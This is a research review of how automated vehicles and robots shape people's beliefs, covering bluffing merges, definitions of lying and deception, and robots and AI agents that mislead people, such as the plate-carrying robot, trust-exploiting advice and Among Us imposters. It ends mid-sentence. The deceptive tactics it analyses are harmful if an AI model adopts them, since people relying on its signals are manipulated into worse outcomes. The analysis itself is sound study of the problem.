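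The label had mixed effects. German drivers on the motorway kept a larger time gap to joining cars labelled with the light band (t(19) = 3.46, p = 0.003). British drivers didn't, but they rated labelled joining cars as somewhat more cooperative. In one part of the paper, Ehrhardt and colleagues attribute this higher rating to cars that held their speed, and in another to cars that slowed. Their analysis found no interaction between the label and the car's behaviour, so there is little basis for assigning the effect to either behaviour.

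So a label like this can change behaviour, but it isn't clear why the German drivers kept more distance. They may have been less sure what an automated car would do, or they may just have disliked being close to one.

### An arrow on the front of the car

A display that shows what the car is about to do is a more direct test than a label. Rettenmaier and Bengler (2021), in *The Matter of How and When*, used such a display in a simulator study with 31 people. Each participant approached a stretch of road narrowed by a parked vehicle on each side, while an automated car approached from the other end. German law doesn't regulate who goes first there, so the driver and the automated car each need to know what the other will do.

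When the car was going to give way, it always slowed in the same two steps, from 30 to 15 km/h and later to a stop. The researchers varied whether it also moved one metre toward the edge of the road, and whether it showed a green arrow on its front that meant the participant could go first. They measured decision time from the start of the signals until the participant's foot began to move toward the accelerator, then subtracted a tenth of a second for detection.

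The most relevant comparison is between slowing alone and slowing with the green arrow, because the car moved the same way in both. Drivers decided significantly faster when they saw the arrow. The overall effect of the signals on decision time was large (partial η² = 0.66, from the 25 people with complete data). The sideways movement also helped, but its effect is harder to interpret because it gave the driver more room. Adding it to the arrow made no significant difference to decision time.

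The arrow contains no information about distance or time to arrival, so a model with only those two inputs can't explain its effect. The arrow probably made drivers more confident that the car would wait. Participants found the car's intention easiest to understand when it used both signals and hardest when it used neither, which is consistent with this explanation.

Drivers may instead have treated the green arrow like a traffic light and obeyed it without thinking about the car. Or the sudden appearance of a bright display may have caught their attention, so they noticed the slowdown sooner. Rettenmaier and Bengler point out that the display attracted attention at once, while a car slowing straight ahead changes very little in a driver's view. An experiment could check this by having the car slow in exactly the same way while showing either a light with no agreed meaning or an orange arrow.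 In this study, the orange arrow appeared only when the car was going to keep its speed and go first, so the arrow's meaning and the car's motion changed together.

At the end of the experiment, the researchers staged a failure. This time only the car's side of the road was blocked, so the law required it to wait. At 50 metres from the obstacle it began to yield, showing the green arrow and moving toward the edge. At 30 metres it switched to an orange arrow, moved back and drove through. All the participants reported noticing the change, and 15 of the 31 crashed, even though in theory they had time to avoid a collision.

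One explanation is that they had concluded the car would wait and were too slow to abandon that belief. In two earlier experiments by the same group, one with only the display and one with only movement, the crash rates after such a failure were 95% and 97%. Correcting a belief may therefore be easier when two signals change together. However, those experiments had different participants, and drivers who have started to accelerate need time to brake whatever they believe. We also can't tell whether the drivers who stopped in time were responding to the arrow or the car's path, because both reversed together in the later experiment.

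### Models in which the driver has beliefs

In *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) assume, contrary to the drift-diffusion models, that drivers act on beliefs about what the other car will do. As in their merging model, each simulated driver forecasts the other car's position, here at 16 moments over the next four seconds, and changes her plan when a collision looks too likely. Drivers communicate their plans through how their cars move, and each uses the other car's movement to update her belief about where it will go.

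Suppose a driver believes another car is travelling at 10 m/s, so she expects it to be 20 metres further along in two seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.7 metres. She then sees that it is doing only 9 m/s. With the settings in the paper, a single update moves her forecast to 18.3 metres and cuts the standard deviation to 0.6 metres. If the new forecast makes a collision on her current path sufficiently less likely, she has no reason to change her plan.

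The simulations produced some recognisable behaviour. In one merge, both drivers braked to avoid a collision, and after about a second the slightly faster one accelerated and went first. But the outcome could depend on small details. In another merge, raising one driver's lower limit for risk from 0.2 to 0.3 reversed who went first. This limit affects when a driver replans and how much safety the new plan must provide. The paper doesn't compare the simulations with human data and leaves that test to later research.

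The merging model by Siebinga and colleagues and the collision-avoidance model by Schumann and colleagues do come with comparisons with human drivers.

| Model | Does the driver have a belief about the other car? | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn, Zgonnikov and colleagues | No, only distance and time to arrival | 19 drivers |
| Overtaking, Mohammad and colleagues | No, only distance, time to arrival and her own speed | 30 drivers |
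| Communication-enabled interaction, Siebinga and colleagues | Yes, about its future positions | None, simulation only |
| Merging in pairs, Siebinga and colleagues | Yes, about its future positions | 18 drivers |
| Collision avoidance, Schumann and colleagues | Yes, including that it will keep to its lane | A simulator study of an oncoming car |

The studies in this table do not settle the question, because none of them fits a model with beliefs and a model without them to the same decisions, and the traffic situations differ between studies. In the left-turn and overtaking experiments, the oncoming car followed a script and never reacted to the driver, so the driver's beliefs about how it would respond probably mattered less than they would in a real merge.

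The two kinds of model are also more similar than they seem. In the simulations of communication-enabled interaction, the driver's belief depends only on the other car's position and speed, and she assumes it will roughly keep that speed. Time to arrival depends on the same assumption. Whichever model fits better, a belief based only on the car's motion is very hard to tell apart from a direct reaction to that motion. Her belief also doesn't cover whether the car would give way if she went first. Unlike the other kind of model, the framework allows for explicit signals such as indicators and lights, which could change a driver's belief while the car's motion stays the same.

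### How an experiment could separate the two

Suppose researchers show two groups of drivers the same automated car approaching as they wait to turn left. They tell one group that the car will brake if a driver pulls out, and the other that it will hold its speed whatever happens. Until a driver moves, both groups see the car at the same distance and with the same time to arrival. If drivers respond only to what they see, the two groups should turn in front of it equally often.

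A difference between the groups would not be quite enough, since people might follow the hint in the instructions. The researchers would also need to measure the belief directly. They could pause the simulator shortly before the decision and ask, "If you turn now, how likely is the car to keep coming at this speed?" None of the four driver experiments included a question like this during an encounter. If the instructions work by changing beliefs, drivers whose answers differ more between the two descriptions should also change their decisions more. The question might make people think about intent, so some drivers should go through the same trials without the pause.

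The same setup could test what drivers do when their belief changes partway through. A display would first show that the car was going to wait and then that it wasn't, with no change in the car's speed or position. The staged failure at the bottleneck was similar, but the car's path also changed. Drivers who rely on what the display means should hesitate or stop, while drivers who rely on distance and time should carry on. The two drift-diffusion models would need to be extended to fit such data, because both end at the first decision and can't represent a driver who changes her mind.

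## When is the belief that the car induces true?

When a car drifts toward the line, the driver behind may come to believe that it will enter her lane (a belief about its path), that it will enter even if she holds her speed (its conditional policy), and that it is trying to get into her lane (its objective). She can be right about the path and the objective but wrong about the policy, and her decision depends on the policy.

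### A forecast that comes true because she believes it

Suppose the merging car always drifts to the line, then enters if the driver brakes and drops back to wait if she doesn't. As before, the drift raises p, the probability she assigns to the car entering if she holds her speed, from 0.05 to 0.3, so she brakes and the car moves in.

She was right that the car was trying to get into her lane. She would also have been right to predict that it would enter, but only because she braked and let it in. If she had ignored the drift, the car would have stayed out. She braked because she believed the car might well enter if she held her speed, which this car would never have done. If she had known its rule, p would have been near 0 and she would have kept going. Afterwards the car was in front of her, as she expected, so the outcome seemed to confirm her false belief.

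One way to measure the damage comes from *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), a paper about agents that reason about each other's reasoning. It uses the victim's regret, which is the gap between what her choice earns and what she would have earned if she could see through the bluff. With the penalties from the merge example (1 for braking, 10 for holding speed when the car enters, 0 for holding speed when it doesn't), the regret works out like this:

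| The car's rule | If she brakes | If she holds speed | Her regret for braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter whatever she does | Enters | Enters | 0 |
| Enter only if she brakes | Enters | Drops back | 1 |
| Stay out (it drifted by accident) | Stays out | Stays out | 1 |

Regret measures how much worse off the mistake left her, but it is the same whether the car bluffed or merely drifted in its lane, so it can't show whether anyone deceived her.

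Her belief is also hard to call false, because she only gave it a probability of 0.3. Suppose that 30 of every 100 vehicles that drift like this would enter no matter what she did. Then 0.3 is the best estimate she can make from the drift alone. But if every car of one make drops back when the driver behind holds her speed, the right probability for that make is close to 0. Her estimate can be accurate for traffic in general and badly wrong about the car in front of her. That make's drift influences her only because other vehicles do force their way in.

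### Chicken, commitment and bluff

In the game of chicken, two drivers race toward each other and each must decide whether to swerve. The merge has the same structure if the car also has something to lose. Suppose the car's penalty is 1 for waiting, 0 for entering in front of a driver who brakes, and 10 for entering in front of one who doesn't. Two outcomes are then stable: the driver brakes and the car enters, or she holds her speed and the car waits. In each, neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. These are the two pure-strategy equilibria that Collins describes for chicken in *Strategic moves and commitment*.

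Defence in Depth's *AI Arms and Influence* (2019) applies to traffic a suggestion from Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about bargaining and nuclear deterrence. You can get the outcome you want by throwing your steering wheel out of the car. Once the other driver sees that you can't swerve, his only sensible choice is to swerve himself. Collins says a commitment like this works only if the other player can observe it and it is irreversible.

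A bluffing robot tries to get the same result without committing. It acts as if it were committed to entering, but would give up if the driver did not yield. The merging car with the hidden abort rule does this.

A car that must always avoid a collision can't meet the second condition, because it must always be able to back out and must do so when necessary. A driver who knows this can hold her speed, confident that the car will wait, so only one of the two stable outcomes is left. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) describes what roboticists call the Freezing Robot Problem, in which people learn that they can step in front of a vehicle that always stops, and the vehicle makes little or no progress.

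The other road user has to work out which kind of car she is facing. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (2026), a benchmark for social interaction in traffic, tests this. In one scenario, the other car is secretly either committed or ready to yield, and the best response is to yield if it is committed and take the gap if it is ready to yield. In another, a pedestrian either crosses or lurches toward the road and stops short. The second scenario is closer to the merge, because the early movement is the same whether or not the pedestrian means to cross.

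### How much of the threat is real?

The car can abort a lane change only while it still has time to stop short of the line. Suppose it is moving sideways at 0.5 m/s, takes half a second to register that the driver in the next lane isn't braking, and can then slow its sideways movement at 1 m/s². It travels 25 centimetres before it reacts and another 12.5 while it stops, so if it was less than about 38 centimetres from the line, it will cross, whatever its abort rule is. At 1 m/s sideways, that distance is one metre. Within that distance, the driver's belief that "it will enter if I hold my speed" is true, at least for part of the car's width.

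Most drivers in the study of cut-ins began to brake only when the other car reached the line. Many drivers may therefore respond at about the time the belief is becoming true. A bluff would mislead the drivers who brake earlier, while the other car could still easily go back.

Schelling (1980) calls this kind of threat "the threat that leaves something to chance". It can work without anyone being certain to carry it out, as long as events might get out of hand. But the chance has to be big enough to justify the response. With a penalty of 10 for being cut off, a fully informed driver would brake only if the true value of p were above 0.1, so the car would have to fail to abort more than one time in ten, which no manufacturer could defend. If the real chance is 0.02, she should hold her speed, and the drift worked because she thought the danger was 15 times greater than it was.

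A much smaller chance would be enough if the collision risked were serious. With a penalty of 10,000 instead of 10, the threshold falls to one in 10,000. The reply therefore has some merit, but a threat can be both true and rarely carried out only if the threatened harm is severe.

We can't tell from a planner's safety limit how real the threat is either. The 2% limit that He and colleagues used applies to the overall probability of getting too close. If the planner assigns a 98% probability to the other person giving way, the limit allows a trajectory that would come too close every time that person doesn't. The car replans and may still abandon that trajectory, so whether the person's belief is true depends on what the later plans would be as well as on the current one.

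Soni and Fox tested a partly real threat on people. They used a model called Sequential Chicken, in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same point and both choose, turn by turn, whether to go slow or fast. Each becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but neither is ever certain to, so there is always some chance that they collide. In the experiment, 27 people each crossed 20 times in front of a small automated vehicle with a top speed of 0.2 m/s. The researchers disabled its normal safety software by removing pedestrians from the images it used to detect obstacles. Someone on board could cut the power by letting go of a handle.

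The participants knew about the operator. In all three emergency stops, the participant admitted to testing the operator on purpose and said they would not have been so aggressive otherwise. The software alone might have kept going, but the vehicle and its operator together would stop, and these participants had correctly worked out that the combined behavior mattered.

The model fitted the pedestrians' behaviour best when it treated a crash as being as bad for them as losing three seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that people trusted the operator to stop the vehicle, or that the figure partly reflects the discomfort of a vehicle coming too close. The fit can't separate how bad people think a crash would be from how likely they think it is. For example, the figure would also be three seconds if people thought a crash was as bad as losing a million seconds but saw only a three-in-a-million chance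 that the operator would fail to prevent it.

If discomfort is enough, a car could make a true threat without ever risking a collision. Suppose the driver knows that the car will drop back, but also that it will first come unpleasantly close, and this would bother her twice as much as braking. Then she should brake even though she has no false belief about the car. (A true threat might still wrong her.)

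### Human drivers who edge in and back off

Human drivers do this too, so an automated car that does it may not be special. Liu, Sun and Tian (2025), in *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, analysed 484 encounters at a junction in Shanghai between a vehicle turning left and one going straight, and inferred each driver's initial intention from changes in speed. Sometimes both drivers intended to go first, and one then gave way. These were turns rather than merges, but they show that a driver who looks determined may still yield.

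Changing your mind is different from bluffing, though. Schelling points out in *Arms and Influence* that nations sometimes bluff, but also sometimes make sincere threats and then change their minds (passage reprinted in Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff*, 2026). Similarly, a driver who edges toward a gap may mean to take it and then lose her nerve. She may not know beforehand what she will do.

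An automated car that replans may be planning to merge and drop that plan only when the driver behind fails to brake, much like a person who loses her nerve. But its developers can run the same software in simulation and find out in advance that it drops back every time the other driver doesn't brake. If they know this, the car is more like a bluffing driver, who knows that she always backs off and edges in because others don't know it.

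Human drivers' past behavior also partly supports the belief that a driver who edges in will force their way through. If a third of the people who edge in would do so, braking for them is sensible. An automated fleet that never forces its way through benefits from the same caution without creating the risk.

### What counts as lying, misleading or deceiving

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to another person, intending that person to believe it. A statement requires conventional signs, such as words, semaphore flags, or a nod in answer to a question. Faking a limp is not a statement, so it can't be a lie.

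Deceiving traditionally means intentionally causing a false belief that you know or believe to be false. It doesn't require a statement. In Kant's example, someone packs a bag as if going on holiday to catch a thief. Many philosophers use "mislead" for causing a false belief, whether intentionally or not, though some count unintentional cases as deception too.

These definitions were written for people, and it isn't obvious what a car intends or believes. One option is to apply them to its designers. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition from earlier work led by Ward that depends only on how agents behave. One agent deceives another about some proposition if three conditions hold:

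- The first agent intentionally causes the other's decision. The test is whether it would be willing to switch to a different policy if the decision it wanted were guaranteed anyway.
- The other agent has a false belief. She acts as if she had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if she had observed that it was false.
- The first agent does not believe the proposition itself.

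In one example, a defender is strong 90% of the time and weak the rest. An attacker wants to attack only a weak defender, but sees only whether the defender retreats or stands its ground. The defender earns 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits its type, which is retreating if weak and standing its ground if strong. A weak defender that retreats is attacked and earns 1, while one that stands its ground avoids an attack and earns 2, so it stands its ground. This passes the test for intention because the weak defender would retreat, and earn 3, if the attacker were going to stay away regardless.

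The merge fits this pattern if the proposition is "this car enters whatever I do". The driver brakes, as she would if she knew the proposition was true, and she would hold her speed if she knew it was false. By this definition she believes it, although in ordinary speech we would hardly say that someone believes something she gives a probability of 0.3. The traditional definition still applies if we describe her belief more carefully, as the false belief that this car poses a serious risk of entering if she holds her speed.

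The toy version of the 2016 planner shows how to check whether the car intends the other driver to brake. The car moves over only because doing so makes her brake, and it would stay in its lane if her braking were guaranteed, so it meets the condition for intention. A car that would move over even if her braking were guaranteed, for example to save time once a gap opened, might not meet it.

### Four manoeuvres

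The verdicts in the table assume that the car really does merge after indicating, and really does wait after backing up.

| Manoeuvre | Lying? | Misleading? | Deceiving, on the traditional definition? | Deceiving, for Sahbane and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicating, then merging | No | Not usually | No | No |
| Edging in with a hidden abort rule | No | Yes, if she brakes because she expects it to enter regardless | Yes, if the designers intended this | Yes, if the car moves over to make her brake |
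| Backing up to let someone go first | No | No | No | No |
| Slowing briefly, then resuming speed | No | Yes, if she concludes that it will wait | Yes, if the designers intended this | Only if that belief decided her action |

An indicator is a conventional sign, so it can serve as a statement, and here the statement is true. It can still mislead, because it signals only that the car intends to move over. If a driver brakes because she thinks the car will move over whatever happens, and the designers were counting on her to do so, they would be paltering, which means misleading someone with a truthful statement.

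A car's external display can also show a false intention. Liu and colleagues call this benevolent deception when it is meant to benefit both parties. Using a game-theoretic model fitted to the Shanghai encounters, they found that it would have increased the time between the two vehicles in 40 of 484 cases. In 28 of these, the car showed that it would yield but meant to go first, and the model predicted that the human driver would yield anyway and slow down more. If the driver accepted the offer instead, both vehicles would go at once. The average gap rose only from 2.12 to 2.23 seconds, and the model assumes that drivers believe the display.

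With edging in, the lack of a conventional sign rules out lying, but Kant's packed bag shows why it can still be deception. The movement is evidence, and the designers may have arranged it so that drivers would draw a false conclusion. If they never thought about what drivers would conclude, the car misleads without deceiving in the traditional sense. (A planner could also arrive at this behaviour without anyone choosing it.)

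In the merge, the designers do more than keep quiet about the abort rule, because the car also gives the other driver new evidence by drifting. So it makes little difference here that philosophers disagree about whether silence is enough to deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes the view that keeping someone ignorant is different from deceiving her, while *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* counts deliberately withholding information as deception if it leads her to a false conclusion.

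Some definitions of deception from robotics would not cover this case. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) defines several kinds of deceptive policy, all in terms of which goal an observer infers. User studies in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) tested paths that exaggerate movement toward a decoy goal. The driver in the merge correctly infers that the car is trying to get into her lane, but she is wrong about what it will do if she doesn't let it in.

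When a car backs up at a junction and then waits, the person who crosses is right about its path and right that it will stay put if she goes. She may wrongly think it is being polite, when its objective is only to get through the junction sooner. By the behavioural test she has no belief about the car's objective, because she would cross either way. That seems wrong as an account of belief, but the test does identify the beliefs that affect her decision. If the car instead moved forward as she crossed, her belief that it would wait would be false, and acting on it could injure her.

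A brief slowdown can mislead a driver about a car's motion even if she never thinks about its intent. In some trials of the left-turn experiment, the car started 5.5 seconds away. If, just as it finished braking, a driver assumed that it would keep its new speed, she would have expected it to arrive in 6.1 seconds. It was 4.5 seconds away because it then sped up again, so she could have turned into a gap 1.6 seconds shorter than she thought. Drivers who turned had usually decided before the car finished braking, when the error would have been only about 0.3 seconds.

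## Can a robot come to mislead people without being told to?

A robot can come to mislead people without being told to, at least in simulation. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) describes a robot that helps a person set a table. The robot can carry two plates at a time but brings only one from the kitchen, so the person concludes that it can't carry two and fetches more herself. The robot's reward depends only on plates and effort, not on what she believes. It misleads her because its planner predicts what she will conclude from each action and what she will do as a result.

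### Four models of the person

The person doesn't know the robot's objective, but the robot knows hers. What the robot should do depends on what it assumes about her, and Losey and Sadigh compare four assumptions:

- She already knows the robot's objective, so there is nothing to teach her.
- The robot can teach her any objective it likes, including a false one.
- She is rational. She learns from what the robot does, but knows that it may be choosing its actions to influence her.
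- She is trusting. She learns from what the robot does, but assumes that it acts as it would if she already knew its objective.

Under the trusting model, planning becomes fairly simple. The planner treats her belief, like the number of plates on the table, as part of the situation that the robot's actions change. It then looks for the actions with the highest total reward, regardless of whether they make her belief more or less accurate.

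### One plate or two

The robot and the person have two trips to the kitchen, and on each trip only one of them can carry plates, up to two. At the end, each scores one point for every plate on the table. On each trip, whoever carries plates loses points equal to the square of the number of plates times a personal parameter, which is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person.

The table shows what happens under each assumption. With the broad prior, she considers every value of the robot's parameter from 0 to 1.5 equally likely. With the confident prior, she is fairly sure from the start that the value is low.

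| The robot's model of her | Her prior | Robot brings | She brings | Her estimate of its parameter | Robot's reward | Her reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows its objective | None needed | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Can be taught anything | None needed | 0, then 0 | 2, then 2 | Above 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Rational | Broad | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 4/7 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Trusting | Broad | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2/3 | 2.8 | 2 |
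| Rational | Confident | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 0.22 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Trusting | Confident | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 0.43 | 2.8 | 2 |

If she knows the robot's objective, the robot does all the carrying. It earns 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 1.2 on each trip with two plates, but only 0.8 with one. Over two trips it earns 2.4, and she gets four plates without any effort.

Now suppose she is trusting and has the broad prior. For a robot with parameter c, two plates are worth 2 − 4c and one plate is worth 1 − c, so an honest robot brings one plate only if c is between 1/3 and 1. When she sees a single plate, she concludes that c is in that range. The mean of her estimate is 2/3, but the true value is 0.2. She brings two plates on the second trip, bringing the total on the table to three. The robot earns 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 and she earns 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2. The robot has gained 0.4 and she has lost 2.

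A rational person realizes that a robot might bring one plate to make her carry the rest. The robot's payoff from doing so is 3 − c, compared with 4 − 8c for doing all the work, so bringing one plate is better for it whenever c is above 1/7. From one plate, she can therefore infer only that c is between 1/7 and 1, and her average estimate is 4/7. By this reasoning, two in nine of the robots that bring one plate would have brought two if she had known their objective. She allows for this and carries the plates anyway. As with the driver who gave the drifting car a probability of 0.3, her estimate is reasonable for robots in general but badly wrong about this one.

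The confident prior protects her only if she is also rational. She thinks nearly every robot finds plates easy to carry, so a robot that brings just one seems more likely to be tricking her than to be weak. The robot can't gain from the trick, so it brings all four. A trusting person with the same prior doesn't consider that the robot might be tricking her. She raises her estimate to 0.43, carries two plates, and ends up with 2 instead of 4. This is the only comparison in the table where trusting the robot leaves her worse off.

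The example is weak on the second trip, which is a small game of chicken because she and the robot would each rather the other carried. Bringing two plates is worth 1 to her, the same as waiting for the robot to bring one. She carries them only because the model assumes that she and the robot settle on the same answer about whose turn it is. Losey and Sadigh list this assumption as a limitation.

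### Pushing a table and balancing a pole

They then simulated a person and a robot pushing a table to a goal. Both wanted the table to reach the goal with little effort of their own. At first, the simulated person underestimated the robot's dislike of effort by a factor of around 50. She corrected her estimate whenever the robot didn't push as she expected.

The robot that planned for a trusting person started by pulling the table away from the goal. This convinced her that it would do little to help, so she took over. Both did better than when the robot used either of the simpler strategies. The robot had partly corrected a mistake of hers, because it really did put much more weight on saving effort than she first thought. But it also gave her the false impression that it didn't care about reaching the goal. When the simulated person never learned from the robot's actions, pulling the table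 away often wasted effort, and the simpler strategies could do better.

In the user study, ten volunteers used a keyboard to move a cart and keep a pole balanced on it, while a virtual robot also pushed the cart. They did five trials with a robot that always helped to right the pole and five with one that began by tipping the pole over. With the second robot, the pole was upright less of the time (p < 0.05) and participants were active more of the time (p < 0.001).

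The study also asked participants what the robot was trying to do, so it is more useful than most for tracing an effect on belief. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that it was trying to keep the pole upright fell from 5.60 for the first robot to 3.45 for the second. They felt they understood the two robots about equally well (5.45 and 5.05, p = 0.38), so if the second robot misled them, they didn't notice.

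Three things weaken the result. First, a pole that the robot has just tipped needs more work whatever the participant believes. The driving experiments had the same problem, because a change in the car's speed also changed the gap. Second, the score for the robot's goal combined two questions, one of which asked whether the robot had a different objective from the participant's. Participants who said it did were right, because the robot's reward included how involved the participant was. Finally, the researchers scripted the tipping themselves, taking inspiration from the trusting model. The study suggests that people draw this kind of conclusion from a robot's behaviour, but the evidence that a planner would find the trick on its own comes from the plate example and the table simulation.

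### Robots built to deceive

It is also possible to tell a robot to deceive people. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2014), in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, wrote the observer's false belief into the objective. Their robot moves toward one of several possible goals, and its path should stop an observer from working out which. The longer version, *Deceptive robot motion* (2015), gives the formula for what the observer infers:

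P(goal | path so far) ∝ exp(−cost so far − cheapest cost from here to the goal) / exp(−cheapest cost from the start to the goal) × P(goal)

This is the efficiency assumption again: a goal becomes less likely the more effort the robot would have wasted if it were heading there. Suppose the robot has spent 3 units of effort, and the cheapest way on costs 4 to its true goal and 2.5 to a decoy. From the start, either would have cost 5. The robot has then wasted 2 units if it is going to the true goal but only half a unit if it is going to the decoy. With equal priors, the observer gives the true goal a probability of only 0.18. The robot picks the path that keeps this probability as low as possible along the whole way:

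minimise ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) dt

With two goals, legible motion comes from doing the opposite.

Dragan and her colleagues first asked six novices and a professional animator to draw deceptive paths. In 67% of cases the novices exaggerated the movement toward the wrong goal, and the formula produces a similar path. In online tests with 234 people, the formula's path fooled far more of them than a straight line did, although by the last stage 65% had identified the right goal. Exaggerating also worked better than making both goals seem equally likely or switching between them. The method also worked on a real robot arm. Some of the people it fooled said that the arm's first movement would have been inefficient if it were reaching for the other bottle.

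Twelve people played a game against the arm, guessing which bottle it would take. Seven thought it had deceived them on purpose, two thought a programmer had designed the movement, and three thought the arm had to move that way for mechanical reasons. Overall, the participants trusted it less afterwards and rated it a better opponent. In a final study, a simulated robot tried to deceive the same people six times in a row. Exaggeration fooled everyone in the first round, but by the sixth it worked less well than an ambiguous path. The most effective strategy over all six rounds was to deceive in some and be truthful in others.

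*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) extends this approach with a planner that chooses paths to inform one observer and mislead another, partly by passing through areas that only one of them can see. In one example, the observer is almost certain for several time steps that the robot is heading for the decoy.

Anyone who reads these robots' objectives can see that they are built to deceive. The plate robot's objective would look harmless, but its intention still shows up in the behavioural test that Sahbane and colleagues use, which checks whether the robot would act differently if it were sure of getting the response it wanted. If the person were certain to bring two plates on the second trip, the robot would do best to bring two on the first, earning 3.2 instead of 2.8, so it brings one only because of what she will do when she sees it.

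### When misleading pays

The plate example suggests that a robot benefits from misleading a person when its objective differs from hers, she is unsure about the robot, and she doesn't expect it to try to influence her. Her uncertainty is the most necessary of these conditions, because a person who knows exactly what the robot will do has nothing to learn from its movements. The third condition isn't always needed, since the table shows that the robot can sometimes mislead a person who does expect to be influenced.

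A robot can also come to mislead a person when their objectives don't differ. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a person and a robot searching 15 sites for threats. The robot scanned each site first and advised the person whether to put on protective gear. Its reward covered only the team's time and the person's health. In one version, the robot's planner used a model in which a person who distrusted the robot tended to do the opposite of what it advised. When trust was low, the robot gave bad advice, because someone who reliably disobeys can be steered as easily as someone who obeys.

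People who started with a trust level of 0.33 ended up at about 0.22 when the robot's scans were accurate. Adding a reward for gaining trust mostly stopped the manipulation and left trust at 0.35, but the average mission score worsened from −768 to −833. When the planner assumed that a distrustful person would use her own judgement, it didn't manipulate her at all. So this robot gave bad advice because of its designers' assumptions about people, even though its goal was the same as the team's.

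*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) similarly finds that an assistant that shares the person's goal can still gain by interfering with what she observes, for example to learn her preferences from how she reacts. That particular incentive disappears if she plays optimally or can tell the assistant what she prefers. The result shows that a shared goal doesn't guarantee openness, though hiding something from a person doesn't always give her a false belief.

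The car modelled by Liu and colleagues, which maximises the total payoff of both drivers, also uses false displays. In 12 of the 40 cases where a false display helped, the car planned to wait but signalled that it would go first. The model predicted that the human driver would hurry through ahead of it, which widened the average gap between them from 1.68 to 1.98 seconds.

Misleading her also has to gain the robot more, on average, than it loses. The robot loses 0.4 on the first trip by bringing one plate instead of two. If she responds, it gains 0.8 on the second trip, because two plates are worth 2 to it when she carries them and only 1.2 when it does. If she were less than 50% likely to respond, the robot would do better to carry the plates.

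### The conditions in the merge

The merge meets the condition about objectives. With the penalties from the game of chicken, a successful bluff lowers the car's penalty by 1 and raises the driver's by 1. If the car's objective gave the driver's braking the same weight as its own waiting, the car would gain nothing by bluffing, but if it gave her braking half that weight, the car would gain by bluffing.

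It also meets the condition about uncertainty, because she doesn't know the car's conditional policy.

The driver in the earlier example brakes even though she expects that cars may try to influence her. She thinks that half of the cars that want her lane would drop back if she held her speed, and that those cars are as likely to drift as the ones that would force their way in. The drift still raises p, her probability that the car would enter if she held her speed, to 0.3. A trusting driver would assume that a car prepared to drop back has no reason to drift, and so drifts no more often than a car that doesn't want her lane. With that assumption, her p would rise to about 0.42. Both drivers brake because p exceeds the threshold of 0.1.

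The difference starts to matter when few cars would force their way in. Suppose only one in ten of the cars that want her lane would enter regardless. After the same drift, the trusting driver's p is 0.12 and she brakes, while the wary driver's is 0.06 and she holds her speed. This is another case of the confident prior from the plate example. A wary driver stops responding to the drift once she thinks fewer than one in six of those cars would force their way in. Because a mistake would be ten times as bad for her as braking, she may keep giving way to cars she suspects are bluffing.

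The driver could also watch what the car does next. In a simulated merge in *Intention Communication and Hypothesis Likelihood in Game-Theoretic Motion Planning* (2022), one car signals that it will make way but keeps its speed. The merging car's planner assigns some probability to the signal being false, detects within a few rounds of planning that the other car isn't slowing, and lets it go first. This works because the merging car has time to wait, but the driver may have to brake before she can see what the car would have done.

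Whether a planner would discover the bluff depends on how it models the human driver. The 2016 planner by Sadigh and colleagues can't plan a bluff, because its simulated driver responds to what the car will actually do. The intersection planner by He and colleagues can plan one, because its simulated driver never suspects that the car is moving the way it does to change her mind. This makes her a trusting person in Losey and Sadigh's sense. The planner's score rises when she yields, whether or not the car would have insisted on going first. A more recent lane-change planner, *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), also models the driver's beliefs about the car, but weighs the car's influence over her against her trust in it.

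### Deception that a system learns

A robot that learns by trial and error might come to mislead people without a model of their beliefs. If drifting makes drivers brake and so gets the robot to its destination sooner, training will reinforce drifting. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that AI systems in general can come to deceive people because deception earns a higher reward, even if no part of them was designed to deceive. This is an argument rather than an experiment, but the plate example shows the same logic in a system small enough to check by hand.

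*Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence from a version of *Among Us* built in Minecraft and played by AI agents that process both images and text. In each match, two imposters tried to kill six crewmates without being identified. The researchers catalogued 23 kinds of deception by the imposters, 11 of which involved actions rather than words, such as pretending to work on the crew's tasks or fleeing after a kill. Across the models compared, behaving like an ordinary crewmate separated winners from losers more clearly than any kind of lying did.

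In one experiment, half of the imposter set-ups gave the AI agent worked examples of deceptive tactics, while the other half gave it only the rules and its role. Because an imposter has to hide its role to win, even the agents without examples didn't have to discover that deception would help them win, only how to deceive. The crewmates they fooled were also AI agents.

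## Can a car influence drivers without misleading them?

The most direct way for a car to influence a driver honestly is to make its true intent easier to see. If a car that is going to wait slows down early, the driver can correctly conclude that it will wait, so she can go first.

### Motion that shows the goal

Legible motion makes a robot's goal clear early, while predictable motion matches what an observer would expect if she already knew the goal. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, found that the two can conflict. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare the difference to handwriting, where people try to write legibly for others but write out of habit in a diary.

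They score a path by the probability that an observer gives to the true goal, averaged over time:

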